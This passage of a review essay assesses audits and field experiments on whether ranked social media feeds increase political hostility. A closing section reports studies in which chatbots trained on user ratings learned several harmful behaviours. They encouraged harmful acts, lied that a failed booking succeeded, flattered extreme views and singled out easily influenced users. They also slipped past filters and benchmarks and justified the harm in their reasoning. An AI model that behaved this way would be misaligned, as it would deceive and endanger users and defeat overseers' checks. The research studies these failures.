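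The most direct test of Russell's argument would be to assign people at random to a myopic or a long-horizon recommender for several months and survey their tastes before and after. An extension is poorly suited to this because a few thousand participants produce far too little data to train a recommender that plans months ahead. Kuaishou came close to such a test when it tried its lifetime-value recommender on its own users, but it published nothing on how their tastes changed.

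## Audits of the feeds people were shown

Testing whether a feed changes people takes months, but checking what the feed contains takes much less time. In an audit of a feed, researchers compare the posts it shows with the posts that the same people would have seen under some other arrangement, called the baseline. The result depends on the choice of baseline. If 12% of the posts in someone's feed attack political opponents, the recommender may favour such posts, or the person may simply follow a lot of angry accounts. A reverse-chronological baseline helps to separate these explanations, because it contains only posts from accounts the person chose to follow.

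### What 806 Twitter users saw in February 2023

CHAI paid for the audit in which Milli and colleagues surveyed Twitter users about individual tweets. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, they recruited 806 Americans through an online work platform, and more than half took part more than once. Each time, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets from the participant's ranked feed, hiding the page while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. The participant then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and their analysis of 26 outcomes.

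| Outcome | Chronological feed | Engagement feed | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed in posts (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader (0 to 4) | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Posts hostile to the author's political opponents | 8.5% | 11.6% | 0.24 |
| Change in the reader's view of the other side (−2 to 2) | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such posts, all posts (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
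| Reader wants such posts, political posts only (−1 to 1) | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |

The increase in anger is substantial relative to the standard deviation, which here measures how much participants' chronological feeds differed from one another. In absolute terms the changes are smaller. The engagement feed contained about one extra hostile post in every 32. Most posts weren't political, and the differences are easier to notice among those that were. In their essay on the audit, Milli and colleagues report that 62% of political posts in the engagement feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% were hostile to the other side, compared with 38%.

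Readers felt more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness with the engagement feed. The researchers had expected them to feel happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their rankings keep people coming back.

The ratings in the last two rows modestly support the claim that engagement is a poor guide to what users want. Participants slightly preferred the engagement feed overall. They liked its political posts less than those in the chronological feed, but on average they still wanted to see them. The ratings are most informative alongside Twitter's own experiments, in which the ranked feed increased the time people spent on the platform. Together, the results suggest that a feed can hold people's attention for longer without showing them posts they want much more.

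The audit found no sign that the ranking kept people from seeing posts from the other political side. Those posts made up 16% of political posts in the engagement feed and 11% in the chronological one, while the share from the reader's own side barely changed. Participants thought slightly worse of the other side after reading the engagement feed.

Participants gave these opinions right after reading a post, and the audit provides no evidence that the opinions lasted. Testing that takes a field experiment, the subject of the next section. The sample is also unusual. About 77% of participants leaned left, and 53% were under 35, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. All of them were willing to install software from a stranger for $10. The audit also covers just two weeks, at a company that had changed owners a few months earlier and was constantly changing its product.

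### Ranking the same posts by what users asked for

If engagement is the wrong objective, one alternative is to ask people what they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this with the posts they had already collected. They scored each post 1 if the participant wanted to see others like it, 0 if the participant was indifferent and −1 if the participant did not want to see others like it, then made a new feed from the ten highest-scoring posts.

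This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement feed, almost entirely because it dropped posts from the other side. It contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side but about as many on the reader's opponents. Readers' feelings about either side afterwards did not differ significantly between the two feeds. People who say they dislike hostility on social media may mostly mean hostility towards their own side.

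Asking users what they want is therefore not a complete remedy, even if they answer honestly and after reflection. But the bias towards one's own side may be specific to politics. Agan and colleagues found that, on Facebook, ranking by stated preferences *reduced* people's exposure to their own racial or religious group.

The average score was about 0.5, so participants must have said yes to at least half the posts, and many posts tied. When the researchers broke ties in the simulated feed in favour of posts without hostility, instead of at random, the feed satisfied participants just as well, contained far less hostility and no longer favoured their own side. Participants hadn't asked for this rule, so it depended on the researchers' own judgment that hostility was bad, which is defensible.

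The simulation had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, and engagement ranking had picked half of them. A platform could search millions of posts for civil ones from the other side, and users might welcome those.

### Twitter's study of political amplification

Twitter could run a much larger audit because, when it introduced the ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users worldwide on the chronological feed as a comparison group. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021) used this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, to find out which politicians gained from ranking. The co-authors included Luca Belli and Moritz Hardt, who had worked with Milli on Twitter's notifications.

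They defined the amplification of a set of posts as

$$\text{amplification} = \frac{\text{share of ranked-feed users who saw any of the posts}}{\text{share of chronological-feed users who did}} - 1$$

so that 0% means equal reach and 100% means double. They applied this to posts by 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries between April and August 2020. In every country but Germany, ranking amplified the main right-wing party significantly more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, at 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Britain it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour.

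Huszár and colleagues found no association between party and amplification in the same data when they measured each politician separately. Both results can be true because a party's reach counts each user once. Suppose two parties each have two politicians, and every politician reaches 100 people on chronological feeds and 200 on ranked ones. Individual amplification is 100% for all four. If the chronological audiences don't overlap, each party reaches 200 people on chronological feeds. If ranking shows one party's politicians to the same 200 people, that party still reaches 200 and its amplification is 0%. If ranking shows the other party's politicians to different people, that party reaches 400 and its amplification is 100%. The finding about parties may therefore reflect how audiences overlap more than any advantage to a typical right-wing politician.

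Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones. This counts against the popular idea that feeds favour extremists, but it has little bearing on Russell's argument, which concerns changes in users rather than the reach of politicians. For American news, the results depended on who had classified the outlets. With one set of ratings, partisan sources on both sides gained more than centrist ones, and the right gained slightly more than the left. With the other, the partisan left stood out for gaining least.

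Huszár and colleagues didn't establish why the right gained more. They also warn that ranking still affected the comparison group, since its members saw posts that people with ranked feeds had shared. They think this made the measured differences smaller than the real ones.

### Why no baseline is neutral

In *Making Amplification Measurable*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) argue that posts have no natural reach for an algorithm to increase, although the word "amplification" suggests they do. They propose measuring only how reach differs between two named algorithms, with users' behaviour held constant and the time period stated. The period matters because users take time to adapt to a new ranking, three to six months in some experiments.

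A chronological feed depends on whom people follow, which the platform influences through its suggestions, search results and past rankings, so it isn't neutral. Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich, who had both studied Twitter's algorithms from inside the company, show this with a simulation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm*. The simulated ranking boosts some of 100 interchangeable accounts, and users follow 5% of the accounts they see. After 50 rounds, the boosted accounts have so many followers that they do as well in a chronological feed as in the ranked one, so the measured amplification is zero. If past rankings had been fair, a large boost would have measured as about four times the reach. If the platform reduces the boost after those 50 rounds, the accounts it favoured can appear to be discriminated against.

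Their simulated users follow accounts at random, which real people don't, so the size of the error is unknown. But its direction is clear enough, because an audit that compares a ranked feed with a chronological one measures what the ranking adds today and misses its past effects on the network. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that their own audit has this limitation.

Most platforms don't offer outsiders even this flawed comparison. Tech Policy Press' *What Will Amplification Mean in Court* gives Twitter's 1% group as a case where the comparison was plausible. Most TikTok recommendations come from accounts the user doesn't follow, so a feed of the newest posts from followed accounts would be a different product. The baseline is now in doubt even on X, which began ranking its Following feed too in November 2025, according to a Social Media Today report cited in *LLM Recommenders Produce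 Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026).

### How unequally a feed distributes attention

Fairness researchers can measure how a feed divides attention between authors without first deciding what a neutral feed would look like. They would normally compare demographic groups, but Twitter mostly didn't know its users' race and had privacy reasons not to guess. Lazovich, Belli and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics*, therefore borrowed the measures that economists use for income. The best known is the Gini index. If $V_p$ is the number of views that author p receives and K is the number of authors,

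$$G = \frac{\sum_p \sum_q |V_p - V_q|}{2K \sum_p V_p}$$

The index is 0 when every author gets the same number of views and approaches 1 when one author gets them all. Four authors with 0, 0, 1 and 9 views have an index of 0.7.

Lazovich and colleagues applied seven such measures to more than 100 million people who posted on Twitter in August 2021. The Gini index was above 0.95 for every kind of engagement. They preferred a simpler measure, the share that goes to the top 1%, because colleagues could understand it at once. In a summary of the work, Lazovich (2022) puts that share at almost 80% of all views and almost 90% of quote tweets. It was about 77% for posts from accounts the reader followed, but close to 99% for some kinds of recommendation from outside the reader's network. Recommendations from outside the network mostly promoted authors who already had an audience rather than unknown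 ones, probably because many of these recommendations travelled through the network of followers.

Some people post far more than others, so unequal exposure doesn't by itself show what the algorithm contributed. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) used volunteers' data to compare what the accounts they followed published with what the volunteers saw. Across those accounts, the Gini index was 0.72 for posts published and 0.83 for posts seen, so ranking made an already unequal distribution more unequal.

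These measures also don't take into account who gets the views, so they would give the same score whether the top 1% were all men or all women. Lazovich and colleagues say the measures can supplement comparisons between groups but never replace them. Equality isn't obviously the goal either, since a feed that gave every author the same number of views would be dreadful to read. Lum and Lazovich suggest tracking inequality together with readers' satisfaction. For overtly harmful posts, they suggest counting how many people see the posts instead of making any comparisons.

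### Audits published in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since relied more on sock puppets, accounts they run themselves. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), presented at FAccT in 2025, used them to study X during the 2024 American election. It reports that after an account followed a few moderately partisan sources, its recommendations quickly filled with posts from like-minded users. New accounts that followed nobody in particular got a feed that leaned right, according to a summary in *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026).

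Sock puppets usually follow a script, so they imitate people poorly. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) instead had the language model GPT-4o run 1,120 accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024. Each account had one of 14 invented personalities, based on census and polling data. The model read each post and decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on.

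| Type of post | Share of Following feed | Change in ranked feed | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39% | +80% | −4% (not significant) |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32% | +37% | +26% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23% | +22% | +25% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6% (not significant) | −1% (not significant) | −17% |

The first two rows agree with what Milli's human participants reported 21 months earlier, so it is less likely that either result came from an unusual sample or an unusual two weeks. The last two rows are harder to explain as personalization, because left-leaning accounts also got more right-leaning posts. This might be why Milli's mostly left-leaning participants saw more posts from the other political side.

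The baseline in this audit has the weakness that Lum and Lazovich describe. The accounts followed users picked from a page of X's own suggestions, and their Following feeds already contained more than twice as many right-leaning posts as left-leaning ones. The percentages in the table leave out this skew, which may have come from X's suggestions or from who was posting after Donald Trump's victory. All the accounts were also new, and a model told to react to at least one post in five may train a feed differently from a person who mostly scrolls.

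The design also allowed a fairness test that is impossible with human volunteers. Within each personality, some accounts displayed a different age, a name of a different gender or another location, but the model behaved the same way. Averaged over all personalities, these changes had no reliable effect. But 26 of 252 comparisons were statistically significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance. The effects ran in opposite directions for different personalities, so an audit that looked only at averages would have missed them. Because each group had only 20 accounts, Morosini and colleagues treat this result as a lead to follow up.

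Whom people follow may matter more than how the platform ranks posts. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) audited Twitter during the 2022 midterm elections, just before Musk bought it. Ranking affected how partisan the election posts were and how much low-quality information people saw, but these effects were small compared with the differences between users with left-leaning and right-leaning networks.

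None of these audits can identify which part of the system produces a skew. *A Code-Level Audit of X* proposes combining them with the code that X now publishes, to trace a skew to the pool of candidate posts, the ranking weights or the boost for paying accounts. Its argument is partly legal, since American law protects platforms from liability for what users post but not necessarily for their own design decisions. Morosini and colleagues doubt that code alone will settle much, because a skew can emerge from what the system optimizes without appearing in any line of code. For example, X's ranking could favour the right simply because right-leaning posts drew more replies, in which case removing the boost for paying accounts would not correct the skew.

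## Field experiments with altered feeds

Most field experiments on feeds measure affective polarization. Participants usually rate each party's supporters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), and researchers compare the two ratings.

### Turning the ranking off and on

The academics who worked with Meta during the 2020 US election published most of their results in 2023. They tested a chronological feed, feeds with fewer reshared posts, feeds with fewer posts from politically like-minded sources, and feeds without political advertisements. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization, according to a review by the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The chronological feed affected people in other ways, changing the political content they saw and reducing their use of the platforms.

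Meta's participants already had ranked feeds, however, so the experiment tested the effect of turning ranking off, which may differ from the effect of turning it on. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they paid American X users to use a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or chronological, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished. Before the experiment, 76% used the ranked feed, X's default, and 24% used the chronological one.

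Among the people who started on the chronological feed, those who moved to the ranked one ended up with more conservative views:

| Started on the chronological feed | Stayed there | Moved to the ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of policy priorities that Republicans favour | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Unfavourable to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |
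| Followed at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

On each of these measures, people who switched away from the ranked feed ended up within about one percentage point of those who stayed on it. Switching in either direction had no significant effect on party loyalty, affective polarization or life satisfaction.

The ranked feed contained more conservative posts than the chronological feed, more posts from political activists and less than half as many from news organisations. Some participants began to follow the conservative activists they came across. By the end, the chronological feeds of people who had moved to ranking contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not. Someone who then switched the ranking off would keep seeing those accounts, which could explain why switching it off changed so little, both here and in Meta's experiment.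 Lum and Lazovich had warned about the same problem based on simulated users.

The explanation is plausible, but nobody in the experiment had the ranking switched on and then off again. Participants had also chosen their own starting settings, and the 1,206 who started on the chronological feed were, on average, older, better educated and more frequent users of X. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for such differences, but people who seek out the chronological setting may also differ in ways no survey recorded.

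These results support part of Russell's claim, because a feed did change people's political views. But he expected algorithms to change people in order to make them more predictable. Here the ranked feed contained more conservative posts and some readers moved in that direction, which can happen without any strategy to make them more predictable.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching between two whole feeds changes many things at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only participants' exposure to hostile political posts. Their browser extension used a language model to check each political post on X for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. They counted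 a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. Such posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw.

The 1,256 participants took part for ten days in the summer of 2024, the first three with unaltered feeds. The researchers ran two experiments in parallel, each with its own control group:

| Compared with the control group | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
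| Hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party the day after, in degrees (95% interval) | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Anger while using X, on a scale of 0 to 100 | −5.05 | +5.13 |

Two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, so chance is a less likely explanation than it would be for either result alone. But both intervals for warmth come close to zero, and the effect sizes are hard to reconcile. Warmth changed by about the same amount in both groups, even though the first saw roughly ten fewer hostile posts per hundred and the second only two or three more. Adding hostility may matter more than removing it, or the estimates may be too imprecise to show how the effect grows with exposure. The changes in anger did not show up in the survey after the experiment, and nobody tested whether the changes in warmth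 lasted beyond the following day.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reshares, and concluded that a platform could probably demote hostile posts without much harm to its business. Their data support this only weakly. People whose feeds ranked hostile posts lower liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reshared 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. The study was too small to establish whether these differences are real, but if they are, demoting hostile posts reduced the rate of likes by 16% and of reshares by 38%, which would be a serious concern for a platform.

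Every participant identified as a Democrat or a Republican, used X on a computer and had a feed with at least 5% political posts. About a quarter of the people screened did not meet the last condition. An average X user would probably change less than the participants did.

### Five alternatives to the platforms' rankings

Piccardi's team looked for content to demote, whereas CHAI's Prosocial Ranking Challenge focused mostly on content to promote. Judges chose three algorithms from an open competition, and the organisers added two that use software from Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped pay for testing them.

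Several of the five draw on bridging-based ranking, which favours bridging content, meaning posts likely to appeal to people on both sides of a political divide. The algorithm called Diverse Approval is the plainest example. A language model estimates, from 1 to 5, how valuable and interesting a post would be to an average Democrat (D) and an average Republican (R). The post's score is the lower of the two:

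$$\text{score} = \min(D, R)$$

If a post gets 5 for Democrats and 2 for Republicans, its score is 2, and the algorithm rejects it because the minimum is 3. A post that gets 3 for both groups passes, although its average is lower. A formula that adds up responses, as engagement ranking does, could easily rank the first post higher. The team didn't systematically check the model's estimates against the opinions of real Democrats and Republicans.

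The two Jigsaw algorithms reorder the posts and comments already in a feed. Uprank Bridging uses B, a post's average score for six qualities that include reasoning, compassion and curiosity. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic subtracts two penalties:

$$\text{score} = B - \tfrac{1}{2}P - \tfrac{1}{2}T$$

P covers persuasive tricks such as fearmongering and stereotyping, and T covers insults, threats and other toxic language. Suppose a well-argued but furious post has B = 0.5, P = 0.4 and T = 0.4, and a mild post has B = 0.2 and no penalties. Uprank Bridging ranks the furious post first. With the penalties, the furious post's score drops to 0.1, so the mild post ranks first.

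The other two algorithms bring in new posts. Challenging Stereotypes replaces the most political fifth of a feed, mainly with posts that contradict political stereotypes, such as one reporting that Texas produces more solar energy than California. Add News inserts posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed.

In March 2026, the Center for Human-Compatible AI published the results of the six-month experiment, which cover 9,386 users. In the table, an asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level, and SD stands for standard deviations.

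| Algorithm | Polarization (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Facebook, minutes a day | X, minutes a day | Reddit, minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
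| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

As part of the fall in polarization, the thermometer gap between the parties, which averaged about 40 degrees, narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Well-being didn't change, and the estimate is precise enough to make an effect larger than 0.04 standard deviations unlikely. The team also found no significant effect on support for political violence, empathy with the other side or knowledge of the news, which even Add News didn't improve.

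Users' reported experience became slightly worse. The survey asked whether they had recently learned something useful on each platform, had a meaningful connection with others there, or seen things that affected them badly or seemed bad for the world. In Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, Stray suggests that more news about the other side may be "kind of a downer", and notes that the team had no real chance to test the algorithms on users first. Add News had the largest estimated effect on both hostility and reported experience, so a company that used it to reduce hostility might have to accept less happy users.

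Participants spent only eight or nine minutes a day on the three sites in the browser that the extension monitored. The changes therefore amount to about 7% less time on Facebook, 11% less on Reddit and 11% more on X. Total time fell by about 2%, which was not significant at the 5% level. Stray says the team doesn't know why X differed. The extension couldn't monitor phones, so participants may have moved some of this time from one device to another.

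### Dropouts, pooling and multiple outcomes

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey, and 3,739 answered the last survey, in January 2025. Early dropout can't have biased the comparison between groups, because the team left every feed unaltered for at least two weeks after sign-up. Later dropout could have biased it if, for example, people who disliked their new feeds quit, but the team found that people in every group were about equally likely to complete a later survey.

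The losses make the results less precise and harder to apply to other people. Participants had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, and 62% were Democrats or leaned that way. Recruiters screened over 250,000 people to find them, at a total cost of more than $400,000.

The team had planned from the start to pool the results from the five algorithms. The pooled result shows whether researchers can design feeds that reduce polarization, but not which design is best. If all five algorithms had the same true effect of −0.027, each would have about a one in three chance of reaching significance on its own, so the two that did are roughly as many as one would expect.

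The pooled figures for time are more doubtful. They supposedly include over 4,000 more users than the figures for the two Jigsaw algorithms alone, yet the results are almost identical. The statistical model compares people only if they enrolled on the same day and, on any given date, had been in the treatment period equally long. The other three algorithms started about a month after the Jigsaw ones, but the control group's nominal start dates followed the Jigsaw schedule. The model probably had nobody to compare users of these three algorithms with, so they didn't affect the result. If so, the reported gain in time on X describes two algorithms instead of five and leaves out Diverse Approval, which cut time on X by half a minute a day.

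The team registered ten primary outcomes in advance. If none of the algorithms had any effect and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one outcome would look significant at the 5% level. The strictest common correction for ten outcomes would require a p-value of 0.005. The decline in reported experience would meet that threshold, but the fall in polarization, with a p-value of about 0.02, would not.

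This correction is arguably too strict for polarization, because four of the five algorithms were designed to reduce it. All five estimates also point in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they share a control group. The 1.5-degree effect on the thermometer was significant only at the 10% level. The finding is probably real, but another experiment could easily fail to replicate it.

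### The experiment on Bluesky

Bluesky, a smaller social network, lets anybody build a feed that other users can choose, so researchers can test a complete feed there without an extension. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) describes an experiment led by William Brady of Northwestern University that *Nature* published in May 2026. His team randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by engagement, one showed them in chronological order, and one gave less weight to politically extreme accounts.

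After the election, people with the engagement feed saw 57.3% more political posts than people with the chronological one. They also overestimated how much supporters of the two parties disliked each other. People with the third feed saw fewer toxic and political posts than people with the engagement feed, and said they enjoyed Bluesky more.

The ranking criteria included a filter for toxic political content, according to the referee correspondence that *Nature* published with Brady's *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*. The design itself therefore probably caused part of the fall in toxic posts, which Kellogg Insight describes as a side effect of reducing extreme users' influence, on the grounds that nobody had programmed the algorithm to moderate content. A referee also noticed that the third feed contained less constructive content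 than the engagement feed, although the team had expected more.

The researchers first planned to make participants' own hostility towards the other party a main outcome. One referee objected that the experiment could not detect effects smaller than 0.10 standard deviations, and that earlier studies had found much smaller ones. The team switched to participants' perceptions of hostility, which are easier to change, and kept participants' own hostility as an exploratory measure. In the exploratory analysis, participants with the chronological feed felt less hostile than those with the engagement feed.

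The team found no effect on how often people liked, shared or posted divisive content. But for most types of content, the data only rule out decreases of more than about 50–70% and increases of more than about 100–175%, so the team could have missed an effect large enough to matter to a platform.

### Why the results differ

Stray attributes the contrast with Meta's results to the researchers testing different algorithms. A chronological feed removes some hostile posts but keeps those from accounts the user follows. In the 2023 audit by Milli and colleagues, the chronological feed had about three fewer hostile posts per hundred than the ranked one, while Piccardi's team removed about ten. The two teams defined hostility differently, but if the effect is roughly proportional to the number of posts removed, switching to a chronological feed would change warmth towards the other party by only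 about 0.7 degrees, which is very hard to detect.

The experiments also measured different things. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in opinions about current events but not in feelings towards the parties, which may be more deeply rooted. Piccardi's 2.1 degrees is the change in warmth towards the other party alone, while CHAI's 1.5 degrees is the change in the gap between feelings towards the two parties. Only about half of CHAI's change seems to have come from warmer feelings towards the other party. Its effect on that warmth is therefore probably about a third the size of Piccardi's, although its participants had used altered feeds for three to four months by the last survey and Piccardi's for only a week. The two studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but there is no sign in them that the effect builds up over time.

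An experiment's results could also depend on its timing and platform. In *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*, Beckwith quotes a commentary by Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker, who warn that what was true of Twitter four years ago may not be relevant to X today.

### What small effects imply about serious harm

CHAI's team compares its 1.5-degree effect to two and a half years of rising polarization in the United States, and Piccardi's team compares its effect to three years. These comparisons sound impressive mainly because polarization rises only about 0.6 degrees a year. CHAI's 1.5 degrees is about 6% of the 24-degree rise over four decades and less than 4% of the present gap between the parties.

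These results count against the idea that today's ranking explains most of the hostility its users feel. They fall far short of supporting Russell's suggestion that feeds helped to revive fascism. However, the experiments changed feeds one person at a time and left everything else in place, including the habits of politicians and publishers who had already adapted to engagement ranking, as the Polish and Spanish parties told Facebook they had. They could also miss severe harm to a few people, because they report averages over everyone or over large groups such as Democrats or men. Anyone who claims that feeds do serious political harm now has to rely mainly on these possibilities, which none of the experiments measured.

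The results also complicate the argument that the harm comes from the objective of maximizing engagement. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic seems to have reduced polarization while increasing the time people spent on X. If so, part of the hostility came from X's ranking optimizing engagement badly, and X could have reduced it without giving up engagement. The Facebook results fit the argument better, since four of the five algorithms lowered the estimated time people spent there.

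### From experiments to live feeds

The Center for Human-Compatible AI gives three reasons to expect larger effects if a platform adopted such an algorithm for everyone. The experiment couldn't change feeds on phones, so participants still saw the usual rankings there. People who become less polarized may share less polarizing material, which would affect their contacts. And creators, journalists and politicians might write more constructive posts if the algorithm rewarded them for it.

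Each reason has some support from other research, but the experiment tested none of them. Creators might instead learn to imitate whatever the classifier counts as compassion or reasoning. Users who find the feed slightly worse might also leave, which would give the platform little reason to keep the algorithm. Stray also calls the effects of changing an algorithm permanent, which is reasonable if he means that a platform can keep the change in place. But nobody surveyed participants after their feeds returned to normal.

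Some live products already use bridging, though for narrower tasks than ranking a whole feed. X's Community Notes, which lets users add context to misleading posts, favours notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree. Meta has used a similar signal to rank comments.

Outsiders can now run whole feeds on Bluesky. *Paper Skygest* (Greenwood and Garg, 2026) describes a feed of academic papers that over 1,000 people use every day. The feed shows that a small university team can keep a personalized feed running for real users, though it isn't designed to bridge political divides. Several members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are building GreenEarth, open-source software that would let people on Bluesky and related apps choose or create prosocial feeds. Stanford University (2025) also suggests that the method Piccardi's team used could one day give people control over their own feeds.

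Testing feeds that people choose for themselves can't show whether a platform-wide change would have larger effects. The people who pick a less hostile feed may be those who least need one, and politicians have little reason to change how they write to suit a feed that few voters see.

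## Tests of the same problem in chatbots trained on user feedback

Vendrov and Nixon hoped in 2019 that work on recommenders would help with more advanced AI, but Rohin Shah doubted it because recommenders don't plan or act in new situations. Chatbots built on large language models are a good way to test whether such work carries over. Companies tune them to people's reactions, as they do with feeds, but chatbots can also give advice and carry out tasks such as booking a flight.

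### Ratings in place of clicks

Companies first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it using feedback on its replies. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid raters compare replies, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the company trains the chatbot to produce replies that the second model predicts raters would prefer. Some companies also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. These forms of feedback are proxies for the quality of an answer, much as clicks are a proxy for the value of a post.

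A thumbs-up is closer to a stated preference than a click is, because the user is deliberately judging the answer. Many proposals for better feeds would replace clicks with such judgments, so chatbots trained on ratings are also a test of those proposals. But a chatbot can earn a better rating by flattering or misleading the user as well as by giving a better answer. Researchers call excessive agreement and flattery sycophancy.

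### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a chatbot would learn the second way. Carroll had earlier built the simulation in which a recommender moved users' preferences around a circle. In this study, the simulated users were language models told how to react. In each round, a small, safety-trained chatbot talked to thousands of them, and they rated the conversations. The researchers trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

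| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal | Encourage it |
| Booking | Can't see that the booking tool has failed | Say the booking succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

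Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in other models, the largest more than three times the size of the first.

In the therapy and politics settings, the chatbot told people what they already wanted to hear, much as a feed shows angry posts to people who click on them. The advice setting is closer to Russell's argument, because the chatbot changed what users did and then received better ratings later in the conversation. It is also the least realistic setting, as the researchers acknowledge, because they assumed that users who took the harmful action would enjoy it.

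Most real users would presumably not reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy test with a mixed population in which as few as 2% of users were easily influenced and the rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot learned to recognize the easily influenced users from their background descriptions and encouraged only them to take drugs. At 2%, a spot check of 100 random conversations would include about two with such users, so a company could easily miss the problem.

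A chatbot can target people in this way only if it has information about them. It usually has none about a paid rater, but many products now store information about their users. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes tests with two weeks of conversations from 38 people. Giving a model a stored profile of the user produced the largest increases in excessive agreement, 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such a profile serves much the same purpose as the click history in a recommender.

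### Remedies that failed in the simulation

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the harmful behaviour fell only a little. The added examples did improve the chatbot's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which made the problem harder to find. Those tests were poor at detecting it anyway, since the trained chatbot scored the same as the original when only 2% of users were easily influenced.

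The researchers then had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This helped in several cases, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead talked users out of travelling (for example, by mentioning the weather in New York). The filter missed this subtler behaviour, which still earned good ratings.

The researchers also let the chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so reading the reasoning would not reliably expose the problem.

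These results came from conversations of only one or two exchanges, so limiting the chatbot to short-term optimization would not have prevented the harm. Training over as many as ten exchanges was too unstable to make the harm noticeably worse. The experiment can't show how many real people are as easily influenced as the simulated users, because the researchers wrote those reactions into the simulated users' instructions. But it does show that a chatbot trained on such people's ratings can learn to identify them, if they exist.

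### When training on ratings increases flattery

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this kind of training makes a chatbot more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Let $\pi_{\text{base}}$ be the model before training, r the learned reward for reply y to message x, and β the strength of the training. The ideal result is

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

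so every reply becomes more or less likely according to its reward.

Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and raters' choices give a reward of 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting the user. After training with β = 1, the model agrees 54% of the time, and with β = 3 it agrees 90% of the time. If the rewards were reversed, training with β = 1 would reduce agreement to 14%. Training on ratings therefore produces flattery only when agreement is more common among highly rewarded replies.

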